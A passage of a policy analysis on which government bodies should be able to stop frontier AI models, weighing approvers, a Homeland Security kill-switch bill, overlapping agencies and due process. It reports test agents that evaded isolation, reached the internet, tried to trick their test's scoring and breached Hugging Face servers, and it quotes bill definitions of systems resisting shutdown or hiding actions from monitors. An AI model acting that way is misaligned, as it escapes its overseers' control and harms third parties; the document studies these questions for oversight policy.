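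Under Anthropic's framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. An approving agency that relied on those reports might learn of a serious fault two weeks after the developer did. By then another agency, a customer or a journalist might well know more about the danger than it does.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would close much of this gap. It would station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. The proposal draws on the Pentagon's practice of keeping its own staff in contractors' factories, and on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners could learn about a change to a model while engineers were still making it. But the proposal does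 not give them the power to suspend a model, so they would have to convince someone who has it.

The approver also needs staff who can understand the information it receives. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy similarly noted that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Under OpenAI's plan, if a staff shortage caused CAISI to run out of time, the model would go on sale with its evaluation unfinished, and CAISI would have an incomplete file to consult in an emergency. But Khan counted only about five frontier developers, so a government team would not have to be very large to know each of them well.

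### Dangers that the review did not cover

Even a complete and current file may not cover the danger that has arisen. The health regulator may have checked thousands of doses against medical guidelines without asking whether outsiders could alter them. Its file would then be of little use on Friday afternoon, and the cybersecurity agency would have the relevant experts.

This happened with a frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer. Officials still sent the export control letter within days of the public release, citing reports that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the reported weakness minor, so the two sides still disagreed about the risk after the preview.

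Amodei's essay similarly warns, from Anthropic's own experience, that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements may spend nearly all its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A licensing law is harder to amend than a company policy. It would also be weakest on the risks that most worry its supporters because, as Khan observed, testers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. A law could give an approver the power to suspend a model for any serious danger, but the approver would have no special claim to expertise outside the subjects it had reviewed.

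### The approver's stake in its own decision

The main objection to giving one body both powers is that it may defend its earlier approval. Officials who suspend a model have to explain why they let it onto the market, so they may ask for stronger proof of danger than an outsider would, or accept the developer's promise of a repair too readily. They may do this in good faith, because people who once judged the evidence sufficient may read new evidence the same way. The European Commission largely avoids this problem because it can restrict models without having approved them.

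Supporters of a single body can reply that the conflict is between people, so the agency can handle it by separating their jobs. One office would approve models, and another, with its own staff and director, would monitor them after release. The monitoring office could read the whole file and order a short suspension without the approval office's consent. The agency would keep its shared records and single legal mandate, and warnings would not have to pass between agencies.

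In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the FAA keeps the power to ground aircraft. The FAA can reject the board's findings but cannot easily hide them from the public. Anthropic's framework would create some of the same pressure by requiring independent evaluators to publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

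Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed a related separation for an AI regulator. They would keep the writing of safety specifications, the testing infrastructure and the evaluations separate in both structure and funding. But they were mainly worried about AI companies' money, and a regulator could follow their advice and still have the same officials approve models and decide whether to suspend them.

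Separate offices would still report to the same agency head, who may have defended the approval in public and who controls both budgets. If the head can overrule the monitoring office's warnings, that office is only as independent as the head allows. Letting it make the final decision on short suspensions would help, but the approval office would probably still advise on when the model could return, since it knows the model best.

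## A separate emergency authority should hold the power to stop

If a different agency holds the power to stop an AI system, the approver's boss no longer controls that power. The head of a cybersecurity agency could suspend the dose-checking service without admitting a mistake. Supporters want an emergency agency to be able to halt an AI system, whoever approved or tested it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security.

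### Why an outsider might decide better

An outside agency has no earlier approval to defend, so it can suspend a system at a lower probability of danger than the approving agency would. Supporters of a separate authority would accept some extra wrongful suspensions where failing to stop a dangerous system could kill people.

Emergency agencies also work different hours from licensing agencies. License reviewers spend months on applications and don't work weekends, while CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, takes reports day and night. In the earlier example, the weekend accounted for much of the health regulator's 72 hours.

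Some of the evidence for stopping a system may be secret. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign government has found a way around a model's safeguards, it can quickly tell officials who hold security clearances, but the health regulator may have nobody on duty with clearance to read the report.

Finally, an emergency agency has no duty to promote the industry. The Commerce Department can take a frontier model offline today, and the FRONTIER Act would also give it the new suspension power. But the department has a legal duty to promote American commerce, so its officials may hesitate to shut down a valuable American export.

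Another argument for separation is that developers in the United States hand over unreleased models for testing voluntarily, and some might stop if the testers could also take those models offline. But separation gives developers only weak protection, because they know that testers may pass an alarming result to another agency. If the testers promised not to share such results, the agency with the power to stop a model would know less about it.

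### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

The United States has twice broken up an agency that both promoted an industry and policed its safety. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear plants and also regulated them. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of going easy on an industry it was trying to create. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Research and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, while licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

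The NRC has been willing to stop plants. In 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. But it has also hesitated, even though it has no duty to promote the industry. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

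The Minerals Management Service used to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the revenue and enforce safety on offshore rigs. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up. One new bureau took over leasing, another took over safety enforcement, and a separate office collected the money. Because Salazar split the agency by order rather than by statute, a later secretary can merge the bureaus again without a vote in Congress, which makes this division easier to undo than the nuclear one.

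Both reforms took safety decisions away from officials who also had to promote the industry or raise money from it, but neither separated approval from suspension. The NRC both licenses reactors and shuts them down, and Salazar's safety bureau could both issue drilling permits and suspend drilling. The reforms therefore support keeping the power to stop AI models out of the Commerce Department, but not keeping it away from whoever reviews the models. A safety regulator with both powers and no duty to promote AI would more closely resemble the NRC.

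The NRC is also a commission whose members serve fixed terms. The president can fire the secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce at will, so moving the power from one department to the other would give it to people with a different mission who still answer to the president.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to require the largest AI companies to be able to stop running a system, cut off all its users, cut off particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. That last measure could let the dose-checking service keep answering patients with last month's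 version while engineers repaired the new one.

The department would act through CISA's director, which weakens two of the arguments for separation. CISA has lost staff, so it may struggle to provide experts at all hours. And because it helps build the government's classified test of frontier models, it might have to explain why that test missed a danger.

The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it offers such a system to others through an interface or hosted service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model released in January would have earned nothing the year before, so its developer might escape the rules for that model until the following January, unless officials counted revenue from earlier models. Homeland Security could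 close this gap in its required annual update of the definitions. The bill might not cover a company that only publishes models for download.

Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident," which the bill defines as any of the following:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
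- A system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario." Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters without permission.

Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm, so an AI agent that hid a trivial action from its monitor could technically cause a covered incident. Any order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

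The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but neither could veto it. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would check compliance through an audit or inspection.

A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours of receiving the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Weekends would count toward both deadlines, so the process would take at most a week. The department would be judging its own order, which will not satisfy people who want an outside judge to confirm an emergency stop. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to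 review it.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, both after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine for some time, but the department could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against it.

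One exemption could undermine the whole scheme. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore face no penalty if it repaired the switch within that time.

### Nobody has to end an order

The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify who ends an order, and it sets no expiry date or conditions for lifting one. Homeland Security could presumably withdraw its order, but the bill would not require it to consider doing so. A company that finished its repairs after three weeks would have missed the 48-hour window for a petition. It could still go to court, but judges would probably ask whether the order was lawful when the department issued it, not whether the repair worked. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, makes orders expire and lets developers apply to have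 them lifted.

This gap matters more for a separate authority than for an approver, because Homeland Security would have no earlier test results to compare with a repaired system's, and the bill does not specify whose tests the department should trust.

### Dangers that have not yet caused an incident

The Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred," which rules out some of the emergencies where an outside authority would be most useful. In the opening example, if nobody has altered a dose yet, no incident has occurred, and the cybersecurity staff could not use the bill's power even if the service ran on a covered system. If attackers had altered some doses, the clearest ground for an order would be the clause on unintended harm, which would apply only once 10 patients had died or damage had reached $100 million.

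The same problem would have arisen with the two Anthropic models in June 2026. Reports that users could get around their safeguards describe a danger, which is not on the list. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presented the bill as a response to that episode, in which it said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law. In the same press release, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase only in the passage on milder measures that companies might have to prepare. Congress could add it to the clause on orders, but that would lead to more wrongful stops.

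### The Hugging Face breach

The other episode Lieu's office cited was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead left one another messages in an internal store of software packages and exploited flaws in that store to reach the internet.

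*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. The attackers most often joined in to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

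It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered any of this, because an incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a test throughout. Homeland Security could reply that Hugging Face never agreed to take part, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI could rely on that phrase.

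Another obstacle was that most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The bill applies to companies that offer a covered system to others, and OpenAI offered different models. Officials would have had to argue that offering those models brought the prototype under the bill too, assuming the prototype had cost enough to develop. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer to customers, also took part, but Greenblatt put its share of the activity at roughly 5 percent. Withdrawing it from customers would have done little to stop a prototype running in OpenAI's own research systems.

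The bill's exclusion for tests is too broad, though there is a good reason to have one. Developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception, and they might test less if every success counted as an incident. But Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before deployment, so the bill may exempt the stage at which several known breaches happened.

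The requirement that an incident "has occurred" would have been much easier to meet. If testing had not been excluded, the agents' unauthorized internet access in late May might already have qualified as a loss of control. But nobody in government knew about it. The table adds the reporting deadlines that two bills would have set if they had been in force and covered the agents' behavior. It counts from June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity.

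| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent reached the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue | |
| July 4 | The agents' activity caused an outage in the package store | Report to Commerce under H.R. 9477 |
| July 11 | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
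| July 12 | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems | Report to Homeland Security under H.R. 9917 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | |
| July 19 | OpenAI began stopping the tests | |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | |

With 15 days to report, OpenAI could have told Homeland Security a day after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and still met the deadline. A duty officer who read Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 would have known about the attack but not which company to send an order to. By the time OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, it was already stopping the tests, but an order could still have required it to preserve evidence.

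The June 27 decision is better evidence for an outside authority. OpenAI's staff saw the warning and decided the test could continue, and the company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An official with no stake in finishing the test might have stopped it two weeks before the attack, but only if OpenAI had passed on the alert immediately.

### Reports to Commerce, orders from Homeland Security

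Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the kill switch bill's Republican sponsor, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, in the U.S. House of Representatives a month before that bill. It would require developers to report dangerous behavior and capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, or sooner if the risk were imminent or ongoing. Its exclusion for tests is narrower than the kill switch bill's, covering behavior only if a test designed to provoke it was the sole cause, customers are not using the model, and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act similarly in deployment. The agents had hacking tasks in ExploitGym, but attacking another company was not one of them, so OpenAI would probably have had to report what they did.

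If Congress passed both of Moran's bills, Commerce could receive a report eight days before Homeland Security did, even though Commerce could not issue the emergency order. Commerce "may" share reports with other agencies but would not have to. It would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about an imminent danger within 48 hours, but neither chamber's homeland security chair is among them. Congress could prevent the delay by requiring Commerce to forward urgent reports to Homeland Security immediately.

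H.R. 9477 also bars governments from using the reports to regulate a developer or take enforcement action against it. An exception lets agencies use them to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, which should cover an emergency order. A developer would probably still dispute in court whether an agency's action was a response to such a risk or enforcement.

### The bill's prospects

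*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates objects to the idea of a kill switch. He told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The Hugging Face breach partly supports him. The agents took over computers, including some of OpenAI's own, but the company could stop its tests once it understood what was happening. Better monitoring would have helped more than a better kill switch. But monitoring does not settle who should act on a warning, and in June the people who received one chose to carry on.

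At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. The reporting bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. The Senate has shown little urgency, and in September it blocked a bill from Senator John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. If Lieu's bill lapses, he can reintroduce it in the next House, where Democrats will have a majority and he will hold his party's fourth-highest post.

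## Several bodies should each be able to order a stop

Moving the emergency power to Homeland Security would still leave the decision to one department, which might miss a danger or hesitate. Congress could instead let several agencies each order a stop without the others' consent. The cybersecurity agency could take the dose-checking service offline on Saturday morning while the health regulator was still deciding, and the health regulator could act on a medical fault that the cybersecurity agency did not understand.

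Overlapping authority is common in American government. The average law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. If Congress passed only the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Department would presumably keep its export controls, so two federal agencies could each take a frontier model offline. The FRONTIER Act would prevent most of this federal overlap, but state courts and the European Commission could still act separately.

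### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in a 1969 article that scholars of bureaucracy still cite. He began with an emergency landing in which the rudder was faulty but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Reformers at the time usually treated two agencies with the same job as a waste of money. Landau used a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that duplication can make an organization more reliable than any of its parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he explained that each added backup multiplies reliability while adding only its own cost. Another political scientist, Jonathan Bendor, illustrated this with car brakes, in an example reproduced on fs.blog. If each brake circuit fails one time in 10 and the circuits are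 independent, two will fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

Much of Landau's evidence came from machines and living organisms, which limits what it can prove about agencies. An agency might make less effort because others share its job, whereas a brake circuit works the same however many backups the car has.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites a 2006 article by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen for the argument that overlapping jurisdiction can produce useful competition between agencies. That argument works best if agencies want the authority. Gersen's later survey, *Designing Agencies* (2011), uses Supreme Court cases to show that sometimes they do not. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted that it had no power over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for years that it could regulate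 tobacco. An agency whose power over AI is unclear might also deny having it, and a second agency could then act instead. But agencies that do want authority over AI might compete by ordering stops too readily.

Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accept that a second agency can protect against the failure of the first. If the offshore drilling regulator neglected safety, they suggest, a Coast Guard inspection might still catch a dangerous rig. But they avoid the word "redundancy" because agencies with overlapping powers often have different skills and remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, for example, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases.

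Freeman and Rossi rely on case studies, some of which count against overlap. Fifteen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and in 2008 Congress's auditors found their oversight inconsistent and their coordination ineffective. Freeman and Rossi would improve coordination rather than merge the agencies, since agencies merged into Homeland Security kept fighting over jurisdiction. Their evidence mostly concerns rules and permits, which take months or years, so it is only a rough guide to emergencies. Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the initiatives the article describes.

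### Misses and wrongful stops under each rule

Bendor's brake example counts only failures to brake. A brake that locks on an empty road has also failed, and each extra circuit makes that more likely. Similarly, each extra agency that can stop an AI system makes an unnecessary stop more likely.

Suppose three agencies each miss 20 percent of real dangers and order a stop in 5 percent of safe cases. These numbers are invented, and for now the agencies make their mistakes independently.

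| Rule | Real dangers missed | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single agency decides | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three can order a stop | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If any one agency can order a stop, a dangerous system keeps running only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of the time. A safe system keeps running only when none of them orders a stop, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of the time. If all three must agree to a stop, they halt a dangerous system only when all three spot the danger, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the time.

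Requiring two of the three agencies to agree leads to fewer missed dangers and fewer wrongful stops than relying on a single agency, because three independent judgments contain more information than one. Whether it is better than letting any one agency act depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 alarms are real. If any one agency can act, the government misses about 1 danger and halts about 128 safe systems. If two must agree, it misses about 10 dangers and halts about 7 safe systems. In this example, letting any one agency act is better only if a missed stop does at least 13 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

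This calculation leaves out delay. In the earlier example, waiting for a second agency to agree added 20 hours, during which a dangerous system could do a lot of damage. That strengthens the case for letting any one agency order a stop.

Wrongful stops also become more likely when more agencies can order one. If a safe service sets off a false alarm once a month, a single agency has a 46 percent chance of wrongly stopping it at least once in a year. With three agencies that can each act alone, the chance is 84 percent.

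### When agencies make the same mistake

Agencies' mistakes are rarely independent, especially if the agencies all learn about a danger from the same company. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) made a similar point about engineering, where backup parts often face the same stresses or share a design error. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA report, states that backups cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a failure that hits all of them at once.

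Suppose that in 10 percent of dangerous cases the developer's incident report leaves out the crucial fact, so every agency that relies on it misses the danger. In the other 90 percent, each agency independently misses the danger one time in nine. Each agency still misses 20 percent of dangers overall, but the chance that all three miss is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent, nearly 13 times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth agency would hardly reduce it.

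Nobody in government knew about the warning that OpenAI's staff received in June 2026, so giving more agencies the power to stop the test would not have helped.

Shared information also weakens the protection against wrongful stops. If all three agencies believe the same false report, requiring their agreement will not keep them from suspending a safe system. They should get some evidence from separate sources, such as the government's own tests, customer complaints and intelligence reports. They can share raw evidence and still judge it separately if each reaches a view before hearing the others' conclusions.

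Separate investigations take up developers' time and money, since three teams may ask for the same records. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that redundant agencies raised compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships.

### Waiting for another agency to act

Even if every agency spots the danger, each may leave the order to another. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) criticized earlier work for treating agencies' behavior as fixed and built a model in which they choose how much effort to put in. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argued that when Congress gives two agencies the same job, the most common result is that one of them gives it up.

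When every agency knows about a danger, adding another agency can make inaction more likely, as a simple game called the volunteer's dilemma shows. Suppose that three agencies all know a system is dangerous. Ordering the stop would bring an agency 1 unit of harm, from lawsuits and angry users, while a disaster would bring each agency 4. An agency on its own would act, since 1 is less than 4, but with three agencies, each would rather another did it. Let *q* be the probability that each agency waits. An agency that waits has an expected harm of 4 × *q*², because the disaster happens only if the other two also wait. Acting and waiting are equally bad when 4 × *q*² = 1, so *q* is 0.5. The chance that all three wait is then 12.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent if there were only two agencies.

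Overlap can help even if agencies try less hard because they know they have backups. If each missed 40 percent of dangers instead of 20, only 6.4 percent would get past all three, again assuming independence. A single agency that missed 20 percent would do better only if each of the three missed more than about 58 percent.

Congress could reduce the waiting by requiring one agency to decide by a deadline and record its reasons. The others would keep their power to order a stop in case it failed to act.

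### Coordination and what it costs in time

Congress can let several agencies act without requiring them to coordinate. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) treats overlap and coordination as separate choices and describes the harm from confusing the two when Congress reorganized federal bank regulation. The table applies four coordination tools to the dose-checking service. Without any of them, the service stops after 25 hours if any one agency can order a stop, and after 87 hours if all three must agree.

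| Tool | Effect on the time to stop |
|---|---|
| Duty to consult | 27 hours if the other agencies have 2 hours to comment; 87 if the cybersecurity agency must wait for the health regulator's full answer |
| Duty to share incident reports at once | Still 25 hours if any one can act; 67 instead of 87 if all must agree |
| Named lead agency, with sole power to act | 25 hours if the cybersecurity agency leads; 87 if the health regulator does |
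| Automatic linkage of two permits | The health regulator's permit lapses as soon as the cybersecurity agency suspends its own, with no second decision |

The strength of a duty to consult matters as much as its deadline. Under American pesticide law, the EPA "may consult" other agencies about an application, so it loses no time if it chooses not to. When it writes pesticide regulations, it must ask two other departments for their views and publish a response to any comments that arrive within 30 days. The federal energy regulator can reject other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licenses only if it publishes findings that the recommendations conflict with the law. The strongest duty requires the other agency's consent, which gives that agency a veto. Freeman and Rossi point out that a weaker duty, such as the one in the Endangered Species Act, can also work like a veto, because an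 agency that ignores the advice risks losing in court. An emergency law should therefore state that consultation cannot delay an order, and let the other agencies comment afterward.

Sharing reports is the least demanding of the four tools, but agencies often arrange it through agreements that courts cannot enforce. Food safety agencies had 71 agreements with one another by 2010 and still coordinated badly. A statutory duty to share reports would be safer, especially since the AI Incident Reporting Act would permit the Commerce Department to pass on what it learns but not require it to.

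Naming a lead agency does not guarantee speed. In 2005, Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009, after months of negotiation, the agencies signed another agreement, with deadlines and a shared record. It also changed the lead agency, usually to the department that managed the land. Progress can be even slower when several agencies have to write a policy together. Weaver (2014) quotes a complaint that the five agencies responsible for a banking rule had left it unfinished.

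Automatic linkage, which California's robotaxi permits come close to, avoids such negotiations, but at the price of the second agency's judgment.

### Any agency can stop, but the approver must agree to a restart

The rule for stopping a system can differ from the rule for restarting it. Any one of the agencies could order a stop, but the system could return only if the agency that approved it agreed. The first agency ready to act could then stop the system without waiting for the others, and the approving agency, which has the original test results, would judge whether the repair had worked.

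But the rule could make wrongful stops more common and longer. Suppose the cybersecurity agency shuts down the dose-checking service at 4 a.m. on Saturday and discovers by noon that the alarm was false. Under a strict version of the rule, it could not withdraw its own order. If the health regulator still needed until 3 p.m. on Monday to decide, patients would go without the service for 59 hours. In the earlier example with 1,000 alarms, a single agency ordered 45 wrongful stops. If each lasted a day, they would add up to 45 days without service. Three agencies that could each act alone would order about 128 wrongful stops, adding up to about 385 days if the approver took three days over each restart.

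The approver also has a reason to delay the restart, because it would share the blame if the system then hurt somebody. But if it wanted to defend its original approval, it might agree to the restart too quickly. Another agency could then order a second stop, and users would not know from week to week whether the service would be available.

A deadline would help. The agency that ordered the stop could be allowed to withdraw it, and otherwise the order would lapse at the deadline unless the approver published specific reasons for keeping the system offline. This would put the burden on the approver, much as hydropower law puts it on the energy regulator. But an understaffed approver might miss the deadline and let a dangerous system return.

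If the agencies disagreed, a third body could decide. After the financial crisis, Congress created a council that can settle disputes between financial regulators. Workplace safety law goes further. One agency writes and enforces the standards, and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Freeman and Rossi think keeping the agencies apart is better than coordinating them in this case. A similar commission could judge restarts without having to defend the approval or the stop, though it would need technical staff who could work quickly.

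The asymmetric rule has a more basic problem for frontier models, because they have no approver who could agree to a restart. Congress could give the restart decision to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, but if Commerce had ordered the stop, the second opinion would come from the same department.

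## Government stops should be rare, graded and bound by procedure

If several agencies can each stop an AI system, wrongful stops become more common. Some critics consider this the greater danger, whichever body holds the power. They would let a government halt a frontier model only rarely, and only after warning the developer and trying a milder measure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Public opinion may push officials to act anyway, since half of US adults in a poll cited in the paper want AI development paused.

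### Notice, repair and appeal

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a July 2026 essay for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposed a procedure for hosted models. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and repair the model, fixed timelines and an appeal. The procedure is based on how software companies handle security flaws, where whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair. Officials would likewise describe the danger to the developer in confidence and escalate only if the repair failed. Even then, they would start with measures short of a shutdown, such as adding safeguards around one capability or limiting access to vetted users.

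Partial restrictions change the earlier calculation about when to act. With a missed stop nine times as harmful as a wrongful one, the threshold for a full stop was 10 percent. Suppose officials could instead impose a restriction that prevented 80 percent of the harm and burdened users 20 percent as much as a full stop. The restriction would then be the best choice at probabilities between about 3 and 31 percent, and a full stop would be best above that range. But officials would need to know where the danger lies to target the restriction well. If it prevented only 20 percent of the harm, it would never be the best choice.

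*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end an incident and to find out who controls it. Blocking some internet addresses might be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model. An AI agent that has escaped its developer's systems may require broader measures and help from several companies. Some narrow tools are already on sale, including one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

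However, if the cybersecurity agency had to give the dose-checking service's operator 48 hours' notice to fix the fault before acting, the service would show altered doses until 4 a.m. on Monday instead of 4 a.m. on Saturday. Officials could avoid much of that harm by restricting the service immediately and giving the operator the 48 hours while the restriction was in force.

Maldonado would require milder remedies first unless there were a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Most disputes would probably be about that exception, because officials in a hurry can describe almost any serious danger as potentially catastrophic. Maldonado also wants a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so that "severe risk" has a fixed technical meaning. Such a scale could work because testers can repeat jailbreaks, but it would help less with loss of control,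 which has no accepted measure.

### Error and favoritism

Officials may stop the wrong model because their evidence is poor, or because they dislike the company that made it. Critics who fear the second can point to Anthropic, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. The government had never done that to an American technology company, according to the National Law Review. An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* said a federal judge found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated illegally against the company's speech. An official who wanted to punish a developer could do more damage by taking its models offline than by designating it a supply-chain risk.

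Graded restrictions can make favoritism easier because somebody must decide who keeps access, whereas a full shutdown treats every customer alike. Officials were to approve access to the June 2026 limited preview of GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Mythos 5, one of the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had forced offline, returned that summer to roughly 100 vetted American institutions. An institution left off such a list could be at a disadvantage to a competitor on it, so the criteria should be public.

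Officials can also favor a company by leaving its dangerous model alone, so making stops rare does not prevent favoritism. It would be better to require officials to act on a defined finding and publish their reasons whether or not they stop a model. Independent review also matters. A judge could examine the Pentagon's designation, but export control law excludes ordinary court review, so a developer whose model goes offline under that law has much less protection.

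### Users who depend on the model

A wrongful stop also harms people who had no part in the dispute. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5, the other Anthropic model, when it went offline. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that it took tools away from defenders although attackers could find similar capabilities elsewhere.

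Defenders had come to rely on such tools. R&D World reported that with an earlier version of Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found. However, Transformer also pointed out that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty, because security teams lack the people to sort and repair them. A team with a months-long backlog of repairs might lose little from a two-week outage.

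Maldonado expects the June shutdown to have lasting effects. Buyers may pay for backup systems, split their work among several vendors and hesitate to use the most capable American models in critical operations. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, urged organizations to plan for a shutdown. But much of this preparation would be sensible anyway, since a hosted model can also fail because of a technical fault, a cyberattack or its developer's bankruptcy. A hospital that cannot manage for a day without one company's model is at risk even if the government never orders a shutdown.

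Supporters of a stronger power can also reply that if officials wait months for better evidence against a dangerous model, many more hospitals may depend on it by the time of a shutdown. Early restrictions can therefore harm users less than a rare but late shutdown. The service's users are also in danger themselves if attackers are altering doses.

### Attacks on the switch

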